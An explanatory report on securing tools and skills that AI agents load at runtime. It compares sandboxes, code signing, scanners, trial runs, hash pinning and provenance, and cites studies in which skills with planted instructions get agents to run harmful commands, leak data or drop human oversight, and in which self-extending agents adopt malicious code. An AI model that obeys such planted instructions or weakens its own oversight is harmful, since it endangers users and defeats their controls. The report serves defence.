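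Updating a tool between an agent's calls is not always safe, because the model may have planned ten calls from the old descriptors and completed only four. Temporal, a platform for long-running work, can keep a whole workflow on the software version it started with.

Waiting for a safe point also delays security fixes. If a long task began with DBHub 0.22.2, keeping that version until the task ends avoids a change halfway through, but it keeps the flaw that lets an agent write to a read-only database.

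## How did earlier systems restrict code that arrived at runtime?

In the 1990s, researchers worked on mobile agents, which are programs that can pause on one computer, move over a network to another, and continue there. They contained no language model, but they posed the same problem as a loaded tool, because a computer had to run code that its owner had neither written nor reviewed. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999), in *Mobile Agent Security*, a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collected the methods then available for protecting computers that ran these agents.

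### Agents that taught each other procedures

*JAM* (Bosse, 2022) describes the JavaScript Agent Machine, a platform for mobile agents. Each agent consists of named activities, which are JavaScript functions, and rules for moving between them. An agent can change both while it runs. In one example, an agent receives a message containing an activity's name and function, adds the activity, and extends its rules to include it. This is dynamic loading in almost the modern sense, because the agent connects a name to code that another agent supplied.

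The example installs the function without inspecting it, so any protection has to come from the platform. JAM compiles an agent's code in an environment where the names of forbidden functions refer to nothing. It has four privilege levels, each with its own permitted operations. A guest, at the lowest level, can do calculations and exchange some data, but cannot copy itself or move to another computer. By default, an activity may run for 200 milliseconds at a time and an agent for five seconds in total. JAM cannot set an exact limit on memory, because JavaScript provides no measure of how much an agent is using.

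Bosse writes that hiding names protects the platform at least against accidents, but that full protection against intruders depends on the underlying JavaScript engine. A function also runs at the privilege level of the agent that receives it, regardless of who wrote it, which is a smaller-scale form of ambient authority.

In *Les Agents comme des interpréteurs Scheme*, Jonquet and Cerri (2008) went further and let one agent change how another interprets messages. Their agents communicate in Scheme, a programming language. In a small demonstration, a "teacher" agent sends a "student" the definition of a procedure for squaring numbers, and the student stores it. The teacher then asks the student to broadcast a message to all its contacts, but the student replies that the command "broadcast" is unknown. The teacher sends code for a new version of the student's message-handling function and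 orders the student to install it. When the teacher repeats the request, the student broadcasts the message.

The student keeps what it learns in a separate environment for that conversation, so its behaviour elsewhere doesn't change. Jonquet and Cerri describe no check on whether the new code is safe. They imagine a future society of agents that teach one another this way. They accept that it would develop unpredictably and that nobody could prove in advance what a given agent can do.

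### Language sandboxes

Java applets, introduced with the first version of Java in 1996, were small programs that a web browser downloaded with a page and ran on the user's machine. Java's Security Manager kept them in a sandbox. According to *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (Race, 2025), an applet could not reach anything on the user's machine without permission, could connect only to the server it came from, and had to ask the user before printing. A text-cleaning applet therefore could not have read the user's login keys without permission, but it could have sent the text it was cleaning back to its publisher.

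The sandbox relied on Java's own library functions, such as the one that opens a file, to call the Security Manager before doing anything sensitive. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal to retire the Security Manager, explains that this was manageable when Java had only eight core packages. As Java grew, its maintainers had to add hundreds of checks throughout the library and define dozens of permissions, some of which interacted in surprising ways.

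A redesign in Java 1.2 treated all code as untrusted by default and let users grant specific permissions to specific programs. This was an improvement in theory, but few developers used it. Someone who only wanted to restrict which files a program could read also had to grant permission for everything else the program did. When a library performed a sensitive operation, the Security Manager checked all the code that had led to it, so the application needed the library's permissions too. The easiest solution was often to grant every permission, which removed the protection. The checks also slowed programs down, and Java left them off by default for programs started from the command line.

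Attackers also found ways around the sandbox. *An in-depth study of more than ten years of Java exploitation* (2016) analysed 87 publicly available exploits. According to its abstract, flaws in many Java versions let intruders bypass the sandbox or disable services. Fraunhofer IEM, one of the institutes behind the study, called Java the main route of attack for cybercriminals in 2013 and 2014. Neither finding shows how much harm applets would have done without a sandbox.

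Browsers stopped supporting the plug-in that ran applets. Reinhold (2024), in *New candidate JEP*, gave the other reasons for disabling the Security Manager: developers had rarely used it on servers, and it took a lot of work to maintain. Java 24 disabled it permanently, and Java 26, released in March 2026, removed the applet package. OpenJDK recommends isolating the whole Java runtime from outside instead, for example in a container. This restricts the program as a whole rather than individual pieces of code, so a plugin has the same access as the program it runs in.

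### Software fault isolation

Software fault isolation confines a piece of code to its own region of memory by rewriting its instructions. It suits code that runs inside the host's own process. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, gave each untrusted module one region for its code and another for its data. All addresses within a region begin with the same bits. Before each write or jump that a checker could not verify in advance, they inserted two instructions that force the address into the right region:

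*safe address* = (*address* AND *mask*) OR *region*

The mask clears the first bits of the address, and the second operation sets them to those of the permitted region. To illustrate with decimal digits, suppose a module may write only to addresses beginning with 7. If it tries to write to 3582, the inserted instructions change the address to 7582. The module can therefore damage its own data but not the host's.

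A module might jump past the inserted instructions. To prevent this, Wahbe and colleagues reserved five of the processor's registers (small internal storage slots) for the inserted code and used a verifier to check the module before it ran. Requests to the operating system, such as to delete a file, had to go through trusted code that checked whether each was safe.

Restricting where a module could write and jump slowed the rewritten test programs by about 4 percent on average on two computers of the time. Restricting what it could read as well raised the average slowdown to about 22 percent on one machine and 18 percent on the other. The slower version is the relevant one for loaded tools, because a module that can read the host's memory may find passwords there.

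The alternative was to give each module a separate address space enforced by hardware, which made every call between module and host much slower. Wahbe and colleagues compared the two approaches in POSTGRES, a database program that can load user-written code. They measured how much software fault isolation slowed four queries, relative to running the same user code unprotected, and estimated the slowdown from separate address spaces.

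| Query | Software fault isolation (measured) | Separate address spaces (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| 7 | 1.8% | 38.6% |
| 8 | 2.7% | 31.2% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 31.9% |

The advantage was large because these queries called the user code up to 1.4 million times, in query 10. An agent might call a text cleaner once every several minutes, so the overhead of crossing a hardware boundary would hardly matter.

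The best-known later use was *Native Client*, a Google system that ran compiled programs in the Chrome browser. The Chromium Blog (2017) announced the end of most support for the portable version, citing low usage and the momentum behind WebAssembly, a code format that works across browsers. According to Chrome for Developers' *Native Client*, Google deprecated the rest in 2020, and ChromeOS 138 was the last stage of the retirement. Google retired the system because of the competing format, not because its isolation failed. WebAssembly also confines each program to its own memory.

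### Proof-carrying code

With proof-carrying code, the author has to prove that a program is safe before anyone runs it. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, designed the method for loading code into the kernel, the core of an operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. It works as follows:

1. The kernel's developers publish a safety policy, such as a rule about which memory a program may read and write.
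2. The program's author supplies the code together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel checks the proof against the code, and runs the code only if the proof is valid.

Checking a proof is mechanical, even when writing it is hard. In tests with packet filters, small programs that select network traffic, the check took one to three milliseconds. The code then ran at full speed, with no further checks.

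The guarantee does not depend on who wrote the code. Jansen and Karygiannis explain that if an attacker alters the code or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the code still obeys the policy. This would solve part of the update problem, because each new version would need its own valid proof and nobody would have to trust the publisher.

The main difficulty was producing the proofs. Jansen and Karygiannis added that the field lacked a standard way to write policies, that proofs could grow very large, and that each proof was tied to a particular kind of machine. The early results concerned memory safety, which is much easier to define than harmlessness. A policy could forbid a text cleaner from opening network connections, but for a tool that sends email, someone would have to express in logic which emails the user wants to send.

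Shipping code with proofs did not become common practice. The Linux kernel runs a related check on small programs loaded into it, analysing each one itself and rejecting any it cannot show to be safe. The program's author does not have to supply a proof, but the kernel also rejects some safe programs that its analysis cannot verify.

### Code signing

A digital signature identifies who signed a piece of code and shows whether it has changed since. The signer computes a hash of the code and encrypts it with a private key. The recipient uses the signer's public key to check that the hash matches the code received. This adds little overhead when the code runs, but it requires a reliable way to find out who owns each key.

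A signature does not limit what the code can do. Jansen and Karygiannis compare early signing schemes to the shrink wrap on a box of software, which shows that the contents are original but not that they work. They describe signing as a deterrent, since an author who can be identified has more to lose. They also warn that many users of Authenticode, Microsoft's signing system for downloaded programs, had come to trust software because it was signed.

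Java could lift its restrictions on an applet signed by a trusted party, giving it the same access as a program installed on the machine. If the publisher of the text cleaner signed its harmful second version, the signature would be valid, and a host that followed the same policy would give the new code full access.

An independent reviewer, rather than its author, could sign the code to certify that it had been inspected. Jansen and Karygiannis favoured this, but noted from experience with government security evaluations that good reviews are hard to get promptly. Signing has outlasted the early versions of the other methods, and current systems use it to tie an approval to specific code.

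### Banning code that arrives later

Some platforms forbid most code that arrives at runtime. Apple's App Store rules require apps to be self-contained and not to download code that changes their features. Google Play forbids apps from downloading executable code from outside Google Play, except for code that runs in an interpreter with only indirect access to Android, such as JavaScript in a web page. Chrome's current extension format, Manifest V3, requires developers to include all of an extension's code in the package they submit for review, though the extension may still download data.

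These bans make a review more useful because a publisher can't get one program approved and then have it download another. But developers have to submit even urgent repairs to the store. Reviewers also have to recognise violations, and the line between code and data is not always clear, since a downloaded settings file can determine much of what a program does.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

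A tool's handler is ordinary code, so all these methods could apply to it. Attacks can also come through text that the model reads, a route that has no equivalent in an applet. The table describes how each method would affect the text cleaner if applied today.

| Method | Harmful code in the first release | Harmful code in an update | Harmful instructions in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language sandbox | Cannot use files or connections that the sandbox denies | The same limits apply | No effect on what the model reads |
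| Software fault isolation | Cannot damage the host's memory; trusted code must still control files and connections | The same limits apply, if the host verifies the new version | No effect |
| Proof-carrying code | Cannot run if it breaks the stated policy | Needs a new proof | No effect, because the proof covers only the code |
| Signing by the author | Runs, with an identified author | Runs, if the author signed it | Identifies who wrote them, if the signature covers the description |
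| Ban on outside code | Depends on the store's review | Must pass through the store again | Depends on review, and may not cover text fetched later |

The last column matters because most of the malicious skills in VirusTotal's October count contained only harmful instructions, which none of these methods was built to check. Chrome's distinction between code and data would also have missed the skill that Air Security built, because that skill relied on a web page containing only text. A browser extension usually just displays or processes the text it downloads, but an agent may follow it as instructions.

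The Scheme agents come closest to this situation, because a message could change how the student handled later messages. But Scheme has exact rules, so a programmer could work out what a given message would do to a given student. A language model follows no such rules when it processes a sentence, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful sentence for a verifier to check against.

Confining a tool also doesn't help if its description makes the model misuse a different tool, as in Li and Gao's experiment with misdirected email. The tool with the harmful description never ran, so a sandbox around it would not have stopped the misuse. The email tool used only the access the user had meant it to have.

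## Can harmful code be caught before it is loaded?

People can check a tool before an agent loads it by searching its files for known warning signs, having a language model read the files, or running the tool in a sandbox and recording what it does. Each method catches some harmful code that the others miss, and each also raises false alarms.

### Pattern scanners and language models

A pattern scanner checks a tool's files against a list of rules. One rule might match a command that reads saved passwords, and another might match an address known to distribute malware. If the first release of the text cleaner contained code for reading login keys, a scanner could flag it in a fraction of a second. The scanner would also flag a backup tool that copies the same keys at the user's request, because its rules are based on what code looks like and don't take the user's wishes into account.

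A language model can take a tool's purpose into account. It may distinguish a backup tool, which has a reason to read login keys, from a text cleaner, which has none. It can also assess plain-language instructions, which are hard to check with fixed rules.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGate*, measured what a language model adds to pattern rules. They used 1,500 harmless skills and 150 malicious ones written for testing. Their 530 rules alone caught 90 percent of the malicious skills but flagged 27.1 percent of the harmless ones. When GPT-5.4-mini reviewed the passages that matched a rule, false alarms fell to 1.13 percent, but detection fell to 77 percent because the model sometimes dismissed a correct warning. The model's results also varied, with 7, 24 and 20 false alarms in three runs with the same settings, spread over three weeks.

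A scanner's results also depend on how it uses the model. Cisco's scanner, with the same model reviewing every file, caught only 18 percent of the malicious skills. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a strict severity threshold that limited the model's influence on the verdict. They designed SkillGate themselves and assumed attackers don't know about it, so its results may be optimistic.

Scanners can also misjudge instructions that change how much human oversight an agent has. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA on instructions that loosen this oversight. Together, the scanners caught about half of these instructions, and only 28 percent of their flags were correct. In most configurations, about a quarter of the flags fell on instructions that tightened oversight, so an author could receive a warning for adding a safeguard.

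Detection results on one collection of skills often don't carry over to another. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) combines 9,740 skills from 13 public sources. Detectors trained on some of the sources flagged too many harmless skills from the others. Existing scanners raised fewer false alarms, but largely because they missed more of the malicious skills.

### Watching a trial run

In July 2026, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, presented SkillDetonate, which judges a skill by what happens when an agent uses it. It works as follows:

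1. An ordinary agent, in this case the host OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, uses the skill inside a sandbox.
2. SkillDetonate records every relevant request to the operating system, such as to read a file, start a program or open a network connection.
3. If the agent or a script tries to read a sensitive file, such as a saved login key, it receives a unique marker instead of the contents.
4. SkillDetonate follows the marker. If a program reads marked data and then writes a new file, the new file counts as marked too, even if the program has compressed or encrypted the data.
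5. If the skill writes new instructions during the run, SkillDetonate passes them to the agent, so the test also covers instructions that did not exist at installation.
6. SkillDetonate raises an alarm if marked data goes to an unapproved network address, if the skill writes outside its permitted folders, or if it installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

The markers also work inside the model's context, where an operating-system monitor normally can't follow data. The model never receives the real key, so if it writes the marker into a command, the data must have come from the protected file.

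Tracking where data goes mainly prevents false alarms. Many legitimate tools read a password and also use the network, which is suspicious only if the password goes somewhere it shouldn't. When Ji and colleagues switched off this tracking, detection hardly changed, but false alarms rose from 2 to 16 percent.

The main test used 150 attacks from a benchmark, each in its original form and in two disguised forms. SkillDetonate caught 98.0 percent of the originals and 96.7 and 95.3 percent of the disguised versions, an average of 97 percent. It wrongly flagged three of 150 harmless skills (2 percent). It caught 89.3 percent of attacks disguised using another team's method. The same paper shows that attackers can disguise malicious skills well enough to evade scanners that only examine files.

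For a more realistic test, the researchers took 703 real malicious skills from *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of skills verified by running them. They kept the 622 whose harmful effect they could reproduce in a Linux sandbox. SkillDetonate caught 87 percent of these, again averaged over the original and disguised forms.

The next table covers only skills in their original form. It compares SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and with a language model that simply classified each skill as malicious or not.

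| Method | Benchmark attacks caught | Real malicious skills caught | False alarms | Average time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 64.0% | 98.6% | 2% | 21 seconds |
| Language model | 55.3% | 84.1% | 0% | 38 seconds |
| SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 87.6% | 2% | 153 seconds |

Cisco's scanner caught more of the undisguised real skills than SkillDetonate did, in a seventh of the time. File scanning is therefore useful against attackers who don't disguise their code, but it is a weak defence against those who do.

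SkillDetonate missed most of the remaining real skills because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not follow it, so there was nothing to observe. A more cautious agent can therefore be less useful for testing, because a skill it ignores may still harm a user whose agent follows the instruction. Other skills needed an online service or account that the sandbox lacked, and a few exceeded the 15-minute time limit. Ji and colleagues suggest building an agent that follows every instruction during tests, but they acknowledge that no trial run is guaranteed to expose all hidden behaviour. The runtime audit by Kan and colleagues had the same limit.

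### How far scanners agree

ClawHub checks each skill with VirusTotal, a pattern scanner, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which partly relies on a language model. Of the 67,453 skill versions Koc and colleagues examined, VirusTotal flagged 7.7 percent, the pattern scanner 6.6 percent, and SkillSpector 48.7 percent. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, more than half, but all three flagged only 468.

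For each pair of scanners, the researchers measured agreement as:

*overlap* = *skills that both flagged* ÷ *skills that at least one flagged*

The overlap was 6.5 percent between VirusTotal and the pattern scanner, 9.4 percent between VirusTotal and SkillSpector, and 10.4 percent between the pattern scanner and SkillSpector.

These numbers make the disagreement look greater than it is, because SkillSpector flags many more skills than the other two scanners. Even if it had flagged all 4,434 skills that the pattern scanner flagged, their overlap would have been only 13.5 percent. It flagged 79 percent of them, compared with the 49 percent or so it would have flagged in a random selection. Koc and colleagues therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was between 0.045 and 0.082 for every pair, so the scanners agreed only slightly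 more often than chance would predict.

The marketplace's final verdicts help to explain why:

| Verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by pattern scanner | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

This pattern makes sense because VirusTotal looks for known malware, while SkillSpector looks for excessive access. For example, SkillSpector gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that copies the user's meeting notes to local files through an existing login. The marketplace rated this skill clean because it does what it says. SkillSpector's warning is useful because it shows users how much access they are granting, but it doesn't mean the skill is malicious.

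About a quarter of the malicious verdicts had no support from any of the three scanners and rested on other information, such as a skill's origin. The table cannot show which scanner is most accurate, because the verdicts are automated and partly based on the scanners' own results.

### Does the agent itself refuse?

An agent's model reads a skill's instructions and sometimes a tool's source code, so it might notice the danger without a separate scanner. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., September 2025) tested this with agents that extend themselves by adopting software from the internet. The paper calls self-improvement with harmful results "misevolution."

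Researchers inserted malicious code into eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples. They converted each project to text, gave it to a model, and asked the model to wrap the project as an MCP tool. The correct response was to notice the danger and refuse.

| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 7.28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.16% |
| GPT-4o | 0.27% |
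| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.27% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each refused one of 371 samples. The models may have failed partly because nobody had asked them to look for danger. When the researchers told them to assess the project's safety first and refuse if it was unsafe, the refusal rate rose to 69.0 percent for Qwen3-235B and 68.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates cover only malicious samples, so they do not show how often the same instruction would make a model refuse harmless projects.

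The models also wrote unsafe tools themselves. In 25 further cases, an agent could create a tool for one task and reuse it for a more sensitive one. On average across eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5 percent of cases, either because the tool had a weakness or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. Checking only code written by outsiders would miss this problem.

Many of the SkillGate researchers also worked on a larger test, *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026). The test used 471 harmful commands from a public library for security testing. Six language models each described every command as routine work, which produced 2,826 skill files. Two agents that could act without asking for permission then had to build a simple web app in a folder containing one of these files.

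The reported attack success rate was 95.5 to 96.1 percent for Gemini CLI with gemini-3-flash, and 71.6 to 74.0 percent for Qwen Code with qwen3-coder-plus. The researchers counted an attack as successful even if the agent only announced that it would run the command. They confirmed that the command ran in only one of 5,629 runs, which they attribute to the sandbox and the two-minute time limit usually stopping the agent first. The success rate therefore measures how often the agents agreed to harmful instructions rather than how often harm would have followed.

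The result for Qwen Code is also less certain than the narrow range suggests. Three small language models judged the transcripts, and their estimates for this agent were 22, 72 and 95 percent. One author checked a sample by hand and estimated 71 percent, plus or minus about five points.

The agents explicitly recognised the danger in only 2 percent of runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the harmful step or mentioned it without committing to it. Qwen Code agreed to 38.5 percent of commands that sent data out of the machine, compared with 95.5 percent for Gemini CLI.

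Some stronger models do better, but not reliably. *SkillsMetric* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 detected a threat in 69.3 percent of attacks hidden in code, compared with 29.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. The two models were not tested on exactly the same attacks, and a model could mention a threat and still carry out part of it.

In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), handwritten malicious skills succeeded in an average of 33.3 percent of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8 percent against GPT-5.4. Against Sonnet, one of the three methods worked in all 40 attempts, so the other two must have failed almost every time. A model that resists most attacks can still be compromised reliably by an attacker who finds one method that works.

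Newer models have come out since these tests, so the percentages are dated. Outside checks would be needed even with a better model, because a model cannot reject code that the host never gives it.

### How many alarms are true?

Even a check as accurate as SkillDetonate would produce mostly false alarms on a typical marketplace. In its benchmark, SkillDetonate detected 97 percent of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless ones. If 1 percent of a marketplace's 10,000 skills were harmful, a check with those rates would flag 97 of the 100 harmful skills and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about a third of the 295 alarms would be correct.

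Precision depends on the share of skills that are harmful (*p*), the detection rate (*d*) and the false alarm rate (*f*):

*precision* = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

With the same detection and false alarm rates, precision changes greatly with the share of harmful skills:

| Harmful skills | True alarms per 10,000 skills | False alarms | Precision | Harmful skills missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
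| 10% | 970 | 180 | 84% | 30 |
| 1% | 97 | 198 | 33% | 3 |
| 0.3% | 29 | 199 | 13% | 1 |

Benchmarks usually contain a much larger share of malicious skills than marketplaces do. In the SkillGate test, 9.1 percent of the skills were malicious, and 87.5 percent of the alarms were correct. With the same detection and false alarm rates, only about 41 percent of alarms would be correct on a marketplace where 1 percent of skills are malicious.

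The false alarm rate also has to be known precisely, but three false alarms among 150 skills are too few to estimate it well. They are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 0.4 to 6 percent. In the example with 1 percent harmful skills, precision could therefore be anywhere from 14 to 71 percent.

### What a marketplace can do with the alarms

A marketplace that deleted every flagged skill in the 1 percent example would remove two harmless skills for each harmful one. It would be better to hold flagged skills until a person has reviewed them. A marketplace can rely more on a pass than on a flag. Only 3 of the 9,705 skills that pass are harmful, so the risk is about 1 in 3,200 for a skill that passes, compared with 1 in 100 for skills overall.

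Reviewing the alarms would be a lot of work but feasible. Suppose ClawHub's 206 malicious verdicts are all correct and cover every malicious skill among its 67,453. At its benchmark rates, SkillDetonate would then raise about 1,545 alarms, of which 200 would be true. One person spending 15 minutes on each alarm would need about ten weeks to review them all. The trial runs would take 119 days on one machine, or a little over a day on a hundred.

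A quick pattern scan could reduce the number of trial runs. If 1 percent of skills were harmful, the SkillGate rules would send only about 28 percent of all skills to a trial. But a tenth of the harmful skills in the SkillGate test matched no rule, so they would skip the trial, and disguised skills would probably skip it more often. Ji and colleagues recommend file scanning as a cheap first filter, but a marketplace that can afford to run every skill could do so and use the file scan to decide which alarms to review first.

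SkillGate blocks a skill if its model rates it as malicious with high confidence, sends less certain cases to human review, and only issues a warning for the least certain ones. It raised 17 false alarms in an average run, but only about 3 of them blocked a harmless skill outright.

A marketplace would have to repeat the check for every new version, and the check would still miss later changes to outside content, such as the web page behind Air Security's demonstration skill.

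## How can an approval be tied to the code that was approved?

A host can rely on an earlier scan or trial run only if it recognises the examined copy of the tool and asks for a new approval when it receives anything else. Kan and colleagues conclude from their update experiments that a permission should belong to the examined code, not to the tool's name. Several methods can do this, and they differ in which changes they detect and how often they interrupt the user.

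### Pinning by hash

The host can pin a tool by storing a hash of the approved code, computing the hash again before loading the tool, and stopping the load if the two differ. If the text cleaner were pinned, its harmful second version could not load without a new approval. Pinning works only if the host compares the hashes, which was the step missing in the Plugin4Shell flaw.

A pin protects only what goes into the hash. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a proposal from March 2026, gives each agent a certificate containing a single hash of its whole list of tools, and each tool's entry in the list includes its own hash. The agent keeps its access only while its current list produces the same hash as the one in the certificate. For open-source tools, the entry's hash covers the source code. For closed-source tools, it covers the public description instead, which consists of the tool's name,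 version and interface. The operator of a closed-source remote text cleaner could therefore replace the handler without changing the hash.

Most tools also run code that their authors did not write. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a lock file that records a hash of each skill and the exact version of every other skill it depends on. A hash of the whole list reveals later edits. But anyone who can rewrite the entire file can also recompute that hash, so the host needs a copy of the hash that is signed or stored elsewhere.

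Pinning only the packages that a tool names directly achieves little. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) studied 20,000 projects that use npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The median GitHub project named 11 packages directly, and these brought in another 150. The researchers reconstructed what each project would have installed at five dates over a year, once with its real version rules and once with every directly named package pinned. Pinning lowered the average number of links through which an update could arrive automatically from 432 to 428.

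In projects with 498 or more packages, pinning tended to increase that number. When pins conflict, npm installs several versions of the same package, and each version can bring in further packages. He and colleagues recommend a lock file that fixes the whole tree of direct and indirect dependencies. But npm applies such a file only to the project at the top of the tree, so a package's own lock file has no effect in other projects that use the package.

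A skill's scripts can fetch packages after the user approves the installation, so some of the code may not be present at approval. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) concludes that the full set of dependencies need not exist even at activation, so a hash of the downloaded folder cannot cover it. The hash would also miss linked content, such as the web page that Air Security's demonstration skill links to. The host could hash that page too, but then any change to it, even a corrected typo, would block the skill.

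### The price of pinning

Using a simulation, He and colleagues also measured the effect of delayed repairs. Pinning raised the average number of packages with known vulnerabilities from 2.13 to 2.70 per project, and the number of outdated direct dependencies from 5.96 to 8.78. In the simulation, nobody updated a pin during the year, so a project that reviews new versions promptly would do better.

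Pins often go stale. Developers using Maven, a package system for Java, pin exact versions by default. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) found that 10 percent of library upgrades could have fixed security vulnerabilities if the libraries' developers had also moved to fresh versions of the packages their code used.

A few well-placed maintainers could do much of the reviewing for everyone else. In a simulation by He and colleagues, the maintainers of 100 important npm packages pinned their direct dependencies and reviewed every update. This reduced the average spread of a harmful update by 30 percent. If npm also let these maintainers pass their whole locked dependency tree on to users, the reduction would be 76 percent. The simulation assumes that the reviewers work instantly and recognise every harmful update, which the scanners described earlier cannot do.

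### Signed tool definitions

A signature lets a host recognise a publisher across many versions, so the host can accept updates without a new pin for each. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes a stricter use of signatures for the Model Context Protocol. The publisher signs a tool's definition, which contains the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions. The host verifies the signature, asks the user to approve the tool, and stores the version number with a hash of the definition.

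The host requests approval again if a new version arrives or if the definition has changed under the same version number, which may be a sign of tampering. An impostor who copies the definition of a well-known tool cannot produce the real publisher's signature without that publisher's private key.

ETDI signs the definition but not the handler's code. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose operator rewrites the server-side code to upload financial documents, while keeping the same name and version number. The signed definition does not have to change. A publisher can add a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal list of requests a service accepts and replies it returns. The hash would reveal a new kind of request, but the wallpaper tool could steal documents without changing its contract. ETDI would miss this change, and the theft could succeed unless another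 control denied the tool access to the documents.

Publishers would also have to protect their signing keys, and users would have to answer a prompt for every new version. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge both drawbacks but do not measure how many prompts users would receive.

### Build provenance

Build provenance is a signed record of the source repository, build system, and automated workflow used to build a package. Build systems can sign these records through Sigstore, a public signing service, by presenting a token that identifies the build. The Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts framework grades build systems by how well they protect the build process.

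At level 2, a hosted build system produces and signs the record. This stops an impostor who uploads a package but cannot produce a record from the real project's repository. Level 3 adds isolation, so one build cannot influence another and the code being built cannot reach the signing credentials. npm's built-in records meet level 2.

An attack in May 2026 exploited that difference. Attackers published 84 harmful package files with valid provenance under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. A misconfigured workflow had let outside code into the project's build system, where it obtained the signing token. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the framework, explains that the provenance records correctly named the repository, build system and workflow. A host that required TanStack's usual build system would therefore have accepted the packages. Both workflow runs that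 published them ended in failure, a warning sign that standard verification tools do not check for.

Level 3 isolation would have blocked that attack, but it does not help if the source itself is harmful. On 1 June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's stolen GitHub account to add malicious code to several of the company's repositories without review. According to Unit 42, Red Hat's own build system then turned this code into at least 32 harmful packages with valid provenance. The packages had a combined average of about 80,000 downloads a week.

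A newer part of the SLSA framework records how each source change was made, including whether the repository's review rules were in force. A host could reject packages that lack this evidence. SLSA also recommends independent rebuilders, who build the same source on their own machines. If a build is reproducible, a tampered-with original will differ from the rebuilders' clean copy.

This evidence, like a signature, does not show that the publisher is honest. Kan and colleagues point out that a harmful update from a real maintainer can pass every provenance check.

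### What Agent Plugins 1.0 requires

Agent Plugins 1.0, released in August 2026, is a common format for packaging skills and MCP servers. Representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed it, and Google is joining as a core maintainer, according to Google's *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*.

The Agent Plugins specification does not require a plugin to carry a hash, a signature or a provenance record. Every plugin needs a manifest, a file that describes it, but the only required fields are the plugin's name and the version of the specification it follows. Eight optional fields cover details such as the author, licence and version number, but none is for integrity data. If a publisher adds a top-level field for a hash, hosts must report it and otherwise ignore it. A host can define its own integrity fields in a section for extensions, but other hosts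 need not read them. Hosts may use the plugin's version number to look for updates, but no rule ties that number to the plugin's contents.

The rules on file access are stricter. A host must refuse to load any packaged file whose path leads outside the plugin's folder. According to the specification, this restriction does not sandbox the programs a plugin starts. Connections to remote servers must be encrypted, which protects data in transit but does not identify the code running on the server.

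Each plugin with a local MCP server also gets a separate data folder, which the host must preserve across updates. The specification recommends this folder for installed dependencies and generated code. A pin on the plugin's own folder would not cover these files, so code that a harmful version left in the data folder could remain after an update to a clean version.

Kirschner (2026), a core maintainer of the plugin format, explains in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* that the developers intentionally left each host to handle publisher identity, provenance and signatures. The same plugin can therefore load in VS Code, Cursor and Codex under three different sets of checks.

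### Compatible updates that add new powers

Any update changes the hash, whether it fixes a typo or gives the agent access to another company's data. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) look for a rule that requires the user's approval only when an update may let the agent do more than before.

The paper's main example is Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its tool `execute_command` accepted two arguments, the command and a time limit, and rejected any others. Version 0.1.35 added a third, `shell`, which can contain any text and selects the command interpreter, the program that reads and runs the command.

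Every old call still works after the update, so a developer would consider it compatible. But if the user had allowed only certain commands, chosen with one interpreter in mind, the same text can do something different in another interpreter, and the user's rule no longer determines what may run. An attacker whose instructions reach the model can now also influence which interpreter is used.

Ameur and colleagues call an argument authority-bearing if its value can change what the tool acts on, whose account it uses, how it runs something, or where data goes. The argument `shell` is authority-bearing, but a limit on the number of search results is not.

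Let *C*(*S*) be the set of all calls that an input schema *S* accepts. An update from *S* to *S′* is compatible if every old call remains valid:

*C*(*S*) ⊆ *C*(*S′*)

Let *V*(*S*) be the set of all combinations of values that those calls can give to the authority-bearing arguments. An approval may carry over only if the update adds no new combination:

*V*(*S′*) ⊆ *V*(*S*)

In Desktop Commander 0.1.34, a call could not set `shell`, so the server chose the shell. In 0.1.35, a call can omit `shell` or set it to any text. Because the new version accepts more inputs than the old one, the user has to approve the tool again.

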